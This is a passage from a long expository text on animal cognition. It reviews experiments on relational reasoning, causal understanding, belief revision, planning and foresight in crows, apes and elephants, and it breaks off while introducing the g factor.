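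Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, raise several objections to the crow experiment. They suggest that the birds might have heard or smelled the mealworms. Those cues could have helped when only one cup held food, but not in the relational trials, where both did. They also object that the experimenter repeated some trials, which can push an animal towards correct answers. But Smirnova and colleagues repeated a trial only if the crow had made no choice, so it did not get a second chance after a mistake.

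Vonk raises a more serious objection, which Dymond and Stewart endorse. A crow may treat a card with two colours as a single two-coloured pattern. It could then choose the other two-coloured card without comparing the items on either. The experiment cannot rule this out. This explanation is close to the entropy explanation, because a display with one colour has a colour entropy of 0 bits and a display with equal amounts of two colours has 1 bit.

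The crows nevertheless applied some rule to a kind of display they had never seen, without reward for doing so, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of premise 2. Smirnova and colleagues think the earlier matching tasks probably gave the birds a broad concept of sameness. The results also count against Premack's early suggestion that an animal needs a system of symbols to match relations, since the crows had none.

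### Relations with different roles

People do much more with relations than judge sameness. Two matching shapes match in either order, but swapping the animals in "the dog chased the cat" changes what happened, because the chaser and the chased have different roles. According to the relational reinterpretation hypothesis of Penn and colleagues, many animals respond to relations they can perceive, but only humans also represent them in terms of abstract roles and reason about how one relation resembles another. For example, a preschool child can understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

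A chimpanzee named Sarah may have done something similar. In 1981 Premack and two colleagues, who had taught her to use plastic tokens, reported that she judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also solved analogies between geometric shapes. But when researchers retested her with shapes twenty years later, they found that she was tracking how many features changed within each pair. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill, because both involved two features. By 2008 nobody had repeated the padlock result with Sarah or any other animal, and Penn and colleagues note that she already knew the objects well.

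Animals do better with some relations from their social lives. A male pinyon jay that watches a stranger defeat a bird who dominates him will later behave as though he expects the stranger to dominate him too, even though he has never fought the stranger. In an experiment with fish, males watched fights that implied a ranking of five rivals. They then stayed closer to a low-ranking rival than to a high-ranking one, though they had never seen those two fight each other. Penn and colleagues accept that associative learning alone cannot explain these results, but they argue that the observer works out only how he should behave towards a rival. They say nobody has shown that he can work out how any two other animals rank against each other.

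People can also relate things that have no perceptible connection. In 1982 Murray Sidman and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children to choose a colour when they saw a line, for example red for a horizontal line and green for a vertical one. The researchers then showed a colour and asked for the line. In repeated tests, only the children answered correctly. According to Dymond and Stewart, later researchers found the same failure in chimpanzees that had specialised language-related training. A sea lion may have succeeded after training with many examples, but nobody had repeated that result by 2016.

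Dymond and Stewart think humans learn to do this through their language community. A child who hears that Mr X is taller than Mr Y can say who is shorter without seeing either man. In replies to *Darwin's mistake*, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie argued that human relational ability depends on a symbol system such as language, and Gary Lupyan argued that people rely heavily on language when they follow abstract rules. If they are right, children without language should struggle with such relations too, and part of the human advantage would come from what people pass on to each other.

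### Traps, tubes and gravity

The trap task tests whether an animal can carry a causal rule over to a new case. In the original experiment, after a monkey had learned to push food away from the trap in a tube, Visalberghi and Limongelli turned the tube over so that the trap pointed upwards and could no longer catch anything. The successful monkey kept avoiding the trap, which they took as a sign that it did not understand why the trap mattered.

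An animal that avoids a harmless trap still gets the food, though, so it has little reason to change its behaviour. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks* (2006), Amanda Seed, with Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, devised a better test for rooks, which do not use tools in the wild. Each tube had two traps, only one of which worked, and the bird had to pull the food away from that one. The researchers then gave the birds tubes that looked different, and finally two tasks that shared no single visual cue with the earlier ones. In *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem* (2007), Tebbich, Seed and colleagues gave rooks a modified version of the original single-trap tube, followed by two new transfer tasks.

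New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild, so they might understand such problems better. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews experiments that tested these crows first on a tube and then on a table with a hole in it. The table has the same causal structure as the tube but looks very different.

| Animals | Solved the first version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Capuchin monkeys (1994) | 1 of 4 | Kept avoiding the harmless trap |
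| Chimpanzees (2000) | 3 of 7 | None distinguished the harmless trap from the working one |
| Rooks (2006) | 7 of 8 | All 7 passed a change of appearance; 1 of 7 passed the two tasks with no shared visual cue |
| Rooks (2007) | 3 of 7 | None passed |
| New Caledonian crows (2009) | 3 of 6 | Passed changes of appearance, the inverted tube and the trap table; failed a tube with two holes |

The tool-making crows went furthest, transferring what they had learned from the tube to the table, which great apes often fail to do when they use tools. The crows must have learned something more general than the look of one tube, such as "don't pull food into a hole". That rule was not enough for the final tube, which they failed, because it had two holes and only one had a base that could trap the food. A crow that understood why food falls would have paid attention to the base as well as the hole. Taylor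 concludes that these birds reason about the observable relation between food and holes, but that there is no evidence they reason about gravity.

Another experiment in Taylor's review had a similar result. Crows learned to open a device by pressing a platform with their beaks. When the experimenters moved the platform out of reach, some crows dropped stones on it. The crows that solved the task in a follow-up experiment did not prefer heavy objects to objects too light to work. They seem to have understood that something had to touch the platform, but not that it had to be heavy.

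Taylor warns against concluding from this that crows cannot understand hidden causes at all. In another experiment, New Caledonian crows worked out how heavy objects were by watching them move in a breeze. Apes do better on the trap tube if they can pull the food towards them. When researchers gave ten apes this option, three learned to avoid the trap, after 44 trials on average. Penn and colleagues point out that these three still failed when they had to push the food, and conclude that apes tie causal knowledge to particular movements. The apes could also have failed because pushing with a stick took so much attention that they had little left for the trap.

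Experiments with children make the second explanation more plausible. In *Space or physics?* (2014), Seed and Josep Call gave children aged two to six a ball on a shelf inside a clear-fronted box. The same object could block the ball in one condition and support it in another. Children solved the problem and its transfers from the age of two and a half if they moved the ball with their fingers. Children of that age did significantly worse if they had to use a tool, even though the physics was the same. A chimpanzee that fails with a stick may also know more than its performance suggests.

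The children's results also depend on the apparatus. According to Penn and colleagues, three-year-olds have solved the trap tube after only a few trials. Horner and Whiten (2007), however, found that three- and four-year-olds had trouble with a trap tube after watching an adult use one. They tended to copy the adult's actions whether or not those actions mattered, while five- and six-year-olds mastered the task. Young children still do better than most of the animals in these experiments, but they succeed so consistently only on tests that suit them.

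### Do apes use only what they see?

Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, tested whether apes rely only on a problem's appearance. They tied food to two strings, one intact and one with a five-centimetre gap, and let six chimpanzees and six bonobos choose which to pull. Five chimpanzees and three bonobos learned to choose the intact string. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the strings, and pieces of string stuck to the top of the lid showed which one below was broken. The apes could have used this cue just as they used the visible gap, but none learned to do so in 100 trials.

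An animal that only associated the sight of a gap with failure should have learned both versions. Seed and colleagues conclude that the apes understood that a broken string does not pull food along. Alternatively, apes might have evolved to pay more attention to the object they are pulling than to something lying on a lid, in which case the result would reflect their attention rather than an understanding of string. Even then, they would be doing more than avoiding anything that looks like a gap.

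Young children performed similarly. Seven of twelve children aged three and a half solved the version with visible strings, but none of those who started with the lid version solved the lid version. Even at six and a half, only three of the six who started with the lid succeeded. To solve it, a child has to treat the string on the lid as a sign for the string underneath, an ability that develops years after children understand that pulling one part of a broken object does not move the other part.

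For this reason, Seed and colleagues reject a simple division between what an animal perceives and the abstract relations that Penn and colleagues reserve for humans. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge: how something looks, physical properties such as solidity and connection, and symbols. They think apes and crows sometimes use physical knowledge, and that the uniquely human part depends on language, culture and teaching.

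### Evidence about evidence

Penn and colleagues also argued in 2008 that there was no compelling evidence that animals reason from an effect back to a cause they have not observed. In a study that bears on this claim, published in *Science* in October 2025, Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda change their minds for good reasons. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025) reports that they ran five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 animals.

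*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a talk, reports two experiments in which 15 chimpanzees had to find food in one of several containers. Each chimpanzee received a clue, chose a container, received another clue and could then choose again. In the first experiment, seeing the food was a strong clue and hearing it rattle was a weak one. In both experiments, the chimpanzees switched significantly more often when the weak clue came first. Chance alone would produce differences that large less than once in a thousand times. If the chimpanzees had simply followed the latest clue, they would have switched equally often in either order, and if they had always stuck to their first choice, they would not have switched at all.

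A harder experiment tested what 22 chimpanzees do when they learn that a clue was misleading. In one version, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in a container and chose it. The experimenter then took out either a stone, which explained the rattle and removed the reason to expect food, or a leaf, which could not have made the noise, so there could still be food inside. In another version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, which explained what the chimpanzee had seen, or a transparent screen.

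The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to switch when the new information undermined the clue, and the difference was about the same for sights and sounds. The leaf was the important control because it was as inedible as the stone. A chimpanzee that was only disappointed to see something other than food should have switched equally often after seeing either one. To respond differently to them, it had to consider what could have made the noise.

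Engelmann told Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that nobody on the team had expected the chimpanzees to manage this. He thinks it is very hard to explain without some kind of reflection on the reasons for a belief. The psychologist Christopher Krupenye, who did not take part, agrees but leaves open what form the reflection takes, since chimpanzees might think mostly in pictures. A simpler possible explanation is that the chimpanzees remembered from experience that stones rattle and leaves do not. Even then, they would be using that knowledge to reinterpret an earlier clue, and the matching results with the glass suggest that they can do so with very different materials.

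Other experiments also suggest that apes keep track of how good their evidence is. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose between cups and then offered to swap the chosen cup for a smaller but certain reward. The chimpanzees accepted more often when they had not seen where the food went. When they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen, they updated their choice accordingly. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* reports that apes and young children look again when new evidence conflicts with equally strong old evidence, starting with the place they first thought was right.

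Chimpanzees also took account of what a competitor knew. In a further test with 22 animals, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports that they changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when the reverse was true. The statistical support is much weaker here, since chance would produce such a difference about once in 23 times. Schleihauf thinks the crucial difference between humans and chimpanzees may be that people give each other reasons and ask for them. That would give humans a large advantage in reasoning together, even if chimpanzees weigh evidence well on their own.

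### What a difference in kind might consist of

Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, use computer simulations to study what a brain would need to reason about roles. They grant that many animals generalise very well. A cat in an unfamiliar house can tell at once which surfaces it can walk on and which spaces it could hide in. To do this, it only has to attach a property, such as "can walk on", to each new surface. Hummel and Heaton use the term "dynamic binding" for the ability to make and undo such attachments as needed. A brain might do this by firing the neurons for the property in step with the neurons for the object.

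A relation such as "x fits inside y" is harder, because both objects can change and each has its own role. The brain has to attach x to one role and y to the other, and then combine the two attachments into a single structure. Many apparent relations do not require this. To reach for a glass, a person has to know how far it is from the hand, but because one end of that distance is always the hand, the brain can treat the distance as a property of the glass. Similarly, a pinyon jay may only have to give each rival a property such as "dominates me", if he is himself one of the birds in every comparison.

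Hummel and Heaton argue that, in addition to dynamic binding, symbolic thought needs the ability to build relations with several roles and the ability to match the parts of one structure to the parts of another. A student does this matching when deciding which quantities in a physics problem correspond to the letters in f = ma. Together these abilities allow a mind to generalise without relying on appearances. Someone who knows that x is larger than y and y is larger than z can conclude that x is larger than z, without knowing what any of them are. If whole relations can also fill roles in other relations, as in "Mary knows that the nucleus is larger than the electron", a mind can build an unlimited number of thoughts from a fixed set of parts.

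Hummel and Heaton ran 17 simulations of systems with and without these two abilities, using tasks in which no feature of an object revealed the answer. The results fitted their hypothesis that basic symbolic thought needs both. Simulations can show what a particular design can do, but not which design a chimpanzee's brain has. These simulations do make the idea of a difference in kind more precise. They also make the difference smaller, because on this account a human brain would need only two additions to abilities that other animals already have. Hummel and Heaton suggest that both additions may have had to arise by mutation in the same organism, which could explain why symbolic thought appeared so late.

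The animal experiments are compatible with such a difference, but not with premise 2 as stated. Crows transferred a rule from a tube to a table, and chimpanzees discounted a rattle when they saw a stone. Neither species has clearly shown that it can assign unfamiliar things to roles and reason from the roles alone. They may lack the necessary mechanism, or they may not have enough memory to hold several roles in mind at once. The second possibility would fit Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory, under which animals should succeed if the problem is simple enough.

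An experiment with hooded crows suggests how to test this. Olga Lazareva and colleagues taught eight crows to choose between five coloured cards, A to E, by rewarding A over B, B over C and so on. Each card had a circle on its underside. For one group, the circles became steadily smaller from A to E, and for the other they were all the same size. The researchers then gave the crows many extra trials in which D was rewarded over E, which should have made D especially attractive to an associative learner. The first group still chose B over D, but the second did not. Penn and colleagues accept that past rewards cannot fully explain this, but they propose a further test. The experimenter would show a crow the size of the circle on an unfamiliar card, X, and then have it choose between X and each of the other five. A crow that understood the order of the circles should choose correctly on the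 first trial with each card.

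## How far ahead animals foresee the results of their actions

An animal that knows a broken string will not pull food along can use that knowledge immediately, but to plan, it has to apply what it knows to a future situation. According to Premise 3, humans plan over long horizons and other animals only over short or fixed ones.

An animal may do well on one of the three measures of horizon (delay, steps and alternatives) and badly on another. *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call, 2012) describes a chimpanzee named Julia who learned to open up to five locked boxes in a row, each holding the key to the next. Her plan had many steps, but the boxes were transparent and all in front of her, so she could see everything she needed. Bonobos and orangutans have kept a tool for 14 hours, but their plan had only two actions, taking the tool and using it. In another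 experiment, food was about to drop from one of two exits of a tube. The apes had only seconds to wait and one action to take, but they usually held a hand under only one exit and did not prepare for the food to fall from the other.

### Tomorrow's hunger

A squirrel can bury nuts by instinct alone, so researchers look for harder cases of foresight. One proposed limit, the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, is that non-human animals cannot act now to satisfy a need that they will have only later (Zentall, 2025, *Episodic memory in animals?*). The hypothesis predicts that a chimpanzee that has just eaten its fill will do nothing about tomorrow's hunger, even though a hungry one may go to great trouble for food.

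The psychologist Endel Tulving based a test of foresight on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, but she cannot have any because she has not brought a spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. To pass the spoon test, an animal has to obtain an object it cannot use at that time and place, keep it, and use it later somewhere else.

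People sometimes find it hard to set aside how they feel at the moment when planning for the future. Musgrave, Koni and colleagues (2023), in *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, mention experiments in which people had to plan after, for example, eating their fill of a particular food. Those who best remembered small details of past events had more trouble disregarding their current state.

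Caroline Raby and colleagues gave western scrub-jays a kind of spoon test in 2007. These birds, members of the crow family, hide food and come back for it. Over six days, each jay alternated mornings between two compartments and learned that only one had breakfast. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave the jays pine nuts, which they could hide in either compartment. The jays hid about three times as many in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment, one compartment offered peanuts for breakfast and the other offered dog kibble, and the jays tended to hide in each compartment the food that it lacked.

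A jay could do this without thinking about the next morning if it had a habit of hiding food wherever that food has been scarce. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) cites later experiments in which birds of the crow family stored food that they would want later, even when this conflicted with what they wanted at the time. But in 2021 Piero Amodio and colleagues tested Eurasian jays, a related species that had seemed to plan in earlier studies, in an experiment where planning and the habit would lead to different patterns of hiding. The jays followed neither pattern and spread their food about evenly. This makes planning by jays less certain than it seemed in 2007, though it does not overturn Raby's result, because the species and the procedure were different.

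Jays also specialise in storing food, so an evolved memory for hiding places may account for some of their success. Apes have no such speciality. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get a reward out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose between the tool and three useless objects, and sent the ape to a waiting room. The experimenters removed the objects it left behind. An hour later, the ape could return and get the reward if it had brought the tool back. In a second series the wait was 14 hours. The apes took the right tool more often than the 25% of trials expected from guessing.

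Mathias and Helena Osvath (2008) let two chimpanzees and an orangutan choose between a grape and a hose with which they could drink fruit soup 70 minutes later. The apes usually chose the hose. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) ran a similar test with ravens. The birds first learned to get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus and by trading a bottle cap with a person. They then chose one object from a tray and had to wait 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. The ravens mostly picked the stone or the cap, even when the tray also held a small piece of food.

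Negative results have also failed to replicate. Dufour and Sterck found that apes could not exchange an object for food after a delay, and other researchers cited this as evidence of poor foresight. In *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), chimpanzees and orangutans succeeded when the experiment was repeated. However, they had received so much training that they might have picked the object only because they associated it with food. Apes seem to be poor at planning how many tools they will need. In an experiment by Bräuer and Call that Musgrave and colleagues mention, apes needed at least eight tools for a future task and made fewer than two on average.

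### Learning that looks like planning

The ravens had already earned food with the stone at least eight times before their first test. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, asked whether this training could explain their choices without any foresight. He used a model of associative learning with two kinds of memory. One, v, holds the value of doing something when the animal sees a particular object. The other, w, holds the value that the sight of the object has acquired. Suppose an animal sees one thing, acts, and then sees the next thing. Both memories then move towards the value of what came next:

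change in v = α × (u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α × (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of what came next, and w′ is the value it has acquired through learning. Lind set u′ at 6 for good food, while a stone or an apparatus has no inborn value. The learning rate, α, was 0.2, so each experience closes a fifth of the gap.

In training, a raven picks up the stone, faces the apparatus, drops the stone in and gets food. The first time, food reinforces only the last action and raises the value of the apparatus from 0 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The second time, picking up the stone leads to the apparatus, which now has a value of 1.2, so picking up the stone also becomes more valuable, even though food never directly follows it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers use it when they click before each treat until the animal will work for the click alone.

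The table shows the calculation over eight trials. It starts every action at Lind's initial value of 1 and omits his small penalty for acting.

| Trials completed | Value of seeing the apparatus | Value of picking up the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

The ravens had also spent time with the useless objects without being rewarded. Lind assumed five such experiences, which would lower the value of picking one up from 1 to 0.33. In his model, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. A raven choosing between the stone and three useless objects will then take the stone about 85% of the time. If we remove the second equation, so that objects cannot acquire value, the figure drops to about 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

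This imaginary raven never thinks about the future. It takes the stone over a small piece of food because it has learned to value the stone more. Learned values last a long time, so waiting 17 hours is hardly more difficult than waiting 15 minutes.

Lind simulated 500 animals in each experiment, and the overall pattern of results matched that of the real animals. The simulated apes did worse than the simulated ravens, as the real ones had, because they received less training and had no chance to learn beforehand which objects were useless. The model fitted worst in a control experiment that Mulcahy and Call had included to rule out simple conditioning. New apes got a reward for returning with the tool but had nothing to use it on, and they brought it back only 2 times in 16. Lind finds this result hard to interpret, because the connection between tool and reward was unclear to begin with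 and some of the apes never attempted the task.

A raven that pictured the next day would also choose the stone, so we cannot tell from the simulations how ravens think. But the simulations show that waiting a long time for a reward is weak evidence of foresight if the animal has often been rewarded for using the same object. Lind suggests giving animals no rewards during the test, so that they cannot learn the right choice from it.

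Experimenters can also avoid this problem by making the right tool depend on the task to come. *Mental time travel in animals* (Latham, Miller and Pedersen, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind by Boeckle and colleagues with New Caledonian crows. Each crow saw one of three baited devices, each of which needed a different tool. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose between the three tools and a piece of apple, and ten minutes after that it could use its choice on the device. All the crows that had passed the training succeeded. A crow that always chose its favourite tool would have failed whenever the device needed a different one. But the crows could have succeeded without foreseeing the task, by learning which tool went with each device and picking the one that matched the device they had seen last.

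Wild chimpanzees also match their tools to the type of termite nest. Musgrave and colleagues examined about 25 hours of video from termite nests in the Republic of Congo, filmed over a year. The chimpanzees fish for termites with plant stems, fraying the ends into a brush. They arrived with 190 of the 239 fishing stems whose origin the researchers could determine, and made, picked up or received the rest at the nest. To open an underground nest, they also need a stout puncturing stick. These sticks last for weeks and are often left at the nest, so chimpanzees have less reason to bring one. On seven occasions, a chimpanzee brought both tools to an underground nest. No chimpanzee brought a puncturing stick to a nest above ground, where it would have been useless.

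That is good evidence that chimpanzees prepare for a particular kind of nest, but weaker evidence about how far ahead they prepare. The cameras covered a small area, so Musgrave and colleagues often could not tell how far a chimpanzee had carried its tools or whether it had seen the nest before making them. They therefore treat the behaviour as planning for a current need, such as hunger, though they suspect that chimpanzees may sometimes plan for later needs.

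### Plans with several steps

Animals have to plan several steps when they need one tool to reach another. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven crows food that they could reach only with a long stick. In the hardest version, a crow had to use a short stick to get a longer one, then use that to get an even longer one. Some crows used all three sticks, including one that had received no training on any part of the task. But crows sometimes fished for long sticks even when there was no food.

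Martin-Ordas and colleagues gave the same problem to fifteen apes without training them on its parts. The apes had their backs to the food while they reached for the sticks, so they could not compare the food and the sticks by eye. When they needed one stick to get a second stick long enough to reach the food, 11 of 12 succeeded on the first trial. When they needed three sticks, only 4 of 12 did, and three of those four had already taken part in a harder experiment, in which each stick was just long enough to reach the next and apes used up to five in a row.

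An ape might succeed without a plan if it always uses its longest stick to get a longer one and then tries for the food. Some results fit this explanation. When the first stick was already long enough, apes still fetched a longer one about half the time, and they did the same when there was no food at all. Only a third of the successful three-stick trials were free of unnecessary or wrong choices. But apes fetched sticks more often when they needed them, and became more selective when longer sticks took more work to retrieve. They seem to have kept the goal in mind without working out every step beforehand.

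*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019) tested planning more directly by putting each stage out of sight of the others. In one condition, a crow had to use a stick to pull a stone out of a tube, while ignoring another tube containing a second stick, and then use the stone to release food from a platform. In the other, it needed a stone to get a stick. While choosing a tube, the crow could not see the apparatus with the food, so it had to remember what was there. The researchers concluded that the crows kept the hidden parts of the problem in mind. This is stronger evidence of planning than a longer sequence in full view, because the crows could not simply react to what was in front of them.

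People follow much longer plans than this when they cook a dinner or build a house. Magnus Enquist, Stefano Ghirlanda and Johan Lind think one reason may be a better memory for the order of events. Their paper *Memory for stimulus sequences* (2017) collected results from 108 experiments with 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals regularly confused a red light followed by a green one with green followed by red, or even with green followed by green. In some tasks they still made such errors after thousands of trials. The hypothesis is that humans remember the sequence itself, while in other animals each event leaves a separate trace in memory and the animal has to judge the order from how strong the traces are.

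Those experiments did not include great apes, but *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (2023) found that bonobos did not remember sequences with any precision either. Five people doing the same task reached 79% correct after about 22 trials.

If the hypothesis is right, an animal could still perform a long series of actions, because the result of each action can prompt the next, as in Lind's model. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) therefore treats the sequences that animals perceive separately from those they perform. But such an animal would probably struggle to imagine familiar events in a new order and work out what would result, which planning often requires.

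The events in a tool task are causally linked, however, whereas the order of coloured lights is arbitrary. Reindl and colleagues report in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025) that both humans and chimpanzees found sequences easier to tell apart when the order made causal sense, which they see as a challenge to the hypothesis. Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025)*, reply that the same data support it. The disagreement continues, but apes plausibly remember arbitrary orders less well than orders in which one event makes the next possible. If so, their results with lights would underestimate how well they can plan with sticks.

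### Preparing for two possibilities

In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf devised a way to test whether apes and small children can prepare for two possible outcomes when only one will happen. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it falls out of one of the two lower ends. Covering one end catches about half the rewards, and covering both can catch them all. Four-year-olds covered both ends from the first trial on, while two-year-olds rarely did.

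Hope and colleagues report that none of the three chimpanzees and five orangutans in the experiment covered both ends on the first trial. Three of the eight did so later, including one chimpanzee that covered both ends in 34 of 84 trials. Redshaw and Suddendorf concluded that the apes prepared for only one possible outcome at a time.

Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, doubted that the tube task tested foresight. They repeated it with six chimpanzees and added a condition in which food always came out of both ends. This removed the uncertainty, and a chimpanzee only had to hold out both hands to get twice as much food. Only four of the six did so, usually after at least 17 trials, and they often went back to using one hand. Failure in the original task could therefore have come from difficulty holding out both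 hands, or from not thinking to do so.

Children may face the same obstacle. Hope and colleagues describe a study in which three-year-olds watched someone cover one end and then both ends. They later covered both ends about as often as four-year-olds, so it seems younger children can understand the two possibilities but do not think of using both hands.

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities* (2021), replaced the tube with rope-pulling, which chimpanzees do readily. They hid a piece of apple in one of two containers, each attached to one end of a rope. A chimpanzee that pulled both ends together got both containers. If it pulled only one, the other end slid out of reach. Six chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when the containers were covered than when they could see the apple inside. In a second experiment, the containers were always covered,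 and nine chimpanzees pulled both ends more often when they had not seen where the apple went than when they had. Chance would produce a difference as large as the one in the second experiment about once in 23 times.

The chimpanzees were less likely to open the second container if they had found food in the first, which suggests that they expected only one piece of apple, not one in each container. Engelmann and colleagues concluded that the chimpanzees must have represented both possibilities at once. A simpler rule, such as "pull everything when unsure", would also produce these results. A chimpanzee could follow it by noticing its own ignorance, without picturing two hiding places. The apple was also already in place, so the experiment tested uncertainty about the present, not the future.

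*Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (Engelmann, Völter and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a chimpanzee had a piece of food on each of two platforms, and would lose a piece to a human competitor if a falling rock tipped its platform. The chimpanzee could prevent this by holding the platform steady. The rock fell through either a straight tube, which put only one platform in danger, or a forked tube, from which it could hit either platform. The chimpanzees held both platforms significantly more often when the tube was forked.

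Redshaw and Suddendorf raised two objections. The forked tube had an opening above each platform, which might have drawn the chimpanzees' attention to both. And a chimpanzee that wanted this food *and* that food might protect both pieces without considering that the rock would hit one *or* the other. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues replied in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals* (2024). They conceded that the first objection identified a possible flaw, but pointed out that the rope experiment did not have it. They also mentioned that, in their own work, chimpanzees choosing between a place that must contain a reward and one that only might did not behave as if they understood the difference. They proposed that sceptics and believers design the next experiments together and agree beforehand on how to interpret each result.

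In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (2026), Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues tested 21 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with a larger forked tube, shaped like an upside-down U. They made it larger because they expected single animals to fail and wanted to see whether two chimpanzees would cover one end each. But in their first session of 18 trials, 11 of the 21 covered both ends by themselves at least once. Four did so in at least half of the trials, and one in all 18. Pairs then covered one end each in only 12 of 684 trials. In a final session alone, eight chimpanzees covered both ends at least half the time.

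Practice with the 2023 task cannot fully explain this, because most of the nine chimpanzees who had not taken part in it also covered both ends at some point. Warren and colleagues think the apparatus may have helped, because its ends were lower and further apart and the chimpanzees could hold on to them for support. The design avoids the objection that the chimpanzees wanted both pieces of food, since only one piece fell each time.

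The experiment leaves another explanation open, as Warren and colleagues acknowledge. Food comes out of tube ends, so a chimpanzee may like to put its hands on them without considering where the food will go. A good control would be a tube with two ends, only one of which is visibly connected to the top. If the chimpanzee also covers both ends of that tube, it is probably not preparing for two possibilities. The experiment refutes the claim that chimpanzees do not spontaneously cover both exits, but why they do so remains uncertain.

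Elephants have found the task harder. Hope and colleagues tested 12 Asian elephants in Thailand, which had to curl their trunks into a scoop to cover both exits. Eight did so at least once, but only one did so fairly regularly, and she started after 205 trials. From then on, she covered both exits in 89 of the 192 trials she did alone and got the food 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% she could expect from covering one exit. Hope and colleagues think she probably learned by trial and error.

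The other elephants may have had little reason to bother. When the food fell into the scoop of Nammei's trunk rather than towards its tip, she caught it less than half the time. The difference between six and twelve small pieces of apple may also matter little to a three-tonne elephant that eats up to 250 kilograms of food a day.

### A grape that is not there

Planning for an event that may never happen requires an animal to represent something that is not real. In 2026 Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye published experiments that used pretence to test this ability in Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up among people, communicated with printed symbols and responded to spoken English. An experimenter pretended to move food between empty containers and then asked Kanzi where it was. When the food was an imaginary grape, Kanzi pointed to the right container in 31 of 45 trials. Someone guessing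 would do that well in about one of every hundred sets of 45 trials.

Kanzi usually chose real juice over pretend juice when offered both, so he probably wasn't just mistaken about what the containers held. He could apparently keep track of an imaginary object without confusing it with a real one, which makes it harder to argue that apes can think only about what is in front of them. But Kanzi only had to follow somebody else's pretence about the present, which is easier than inventing a possible future and preparing for it.

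One ape's success is enough to refute the claim that no ape can represent an imaginary object, but not to show that apes in general can. Kanzi, who died in March 2025, had spent decades with people who talked to him and played with him, and this may have taught him to follow pretence. Or most bonobos may have the ability, and Kanzi's training may only have allowed the experimenters to ask him about it. To find out, researchers would have to test bonobos raised by their own mothers, without relying on spoken questions.

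## General intelligence in animals: a difference of degree or of kind

If someone interrupts a digger wasp while it is measuring a hole for its larva, it has to start the whole sequence again. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, use the wasp as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is inflexible. In psychology, a module is an evolved mechanism that handles only one kind of problem. An animal whose mind consisted entirely of modules would fit premise 2, because it could do well only in situations like those its ancestors faced.

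The tool-making crows and the chimpanzees that weighed evidence were more flexible than the wasp, but each experiment tested only one kind of problem. A crow could have a specialised module that makes it excellent at problems with objects and holes but not much else. To look for a more general ability, researchers give the same animals many different tasks and check whether those that do well on one also tend to do well on the others.

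### How to extract a *g* factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The *g* factor summarises this tendency in a single number for each person. It works the same way for animals. Suppose a researcher gives four tasks to a hundred mice and calculates how strongly the scores on each pair of tasks are correlated, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. These numbers are invented:

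| | Maze | Puzzle | Smell | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Puzzle | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Smell | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Memory | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

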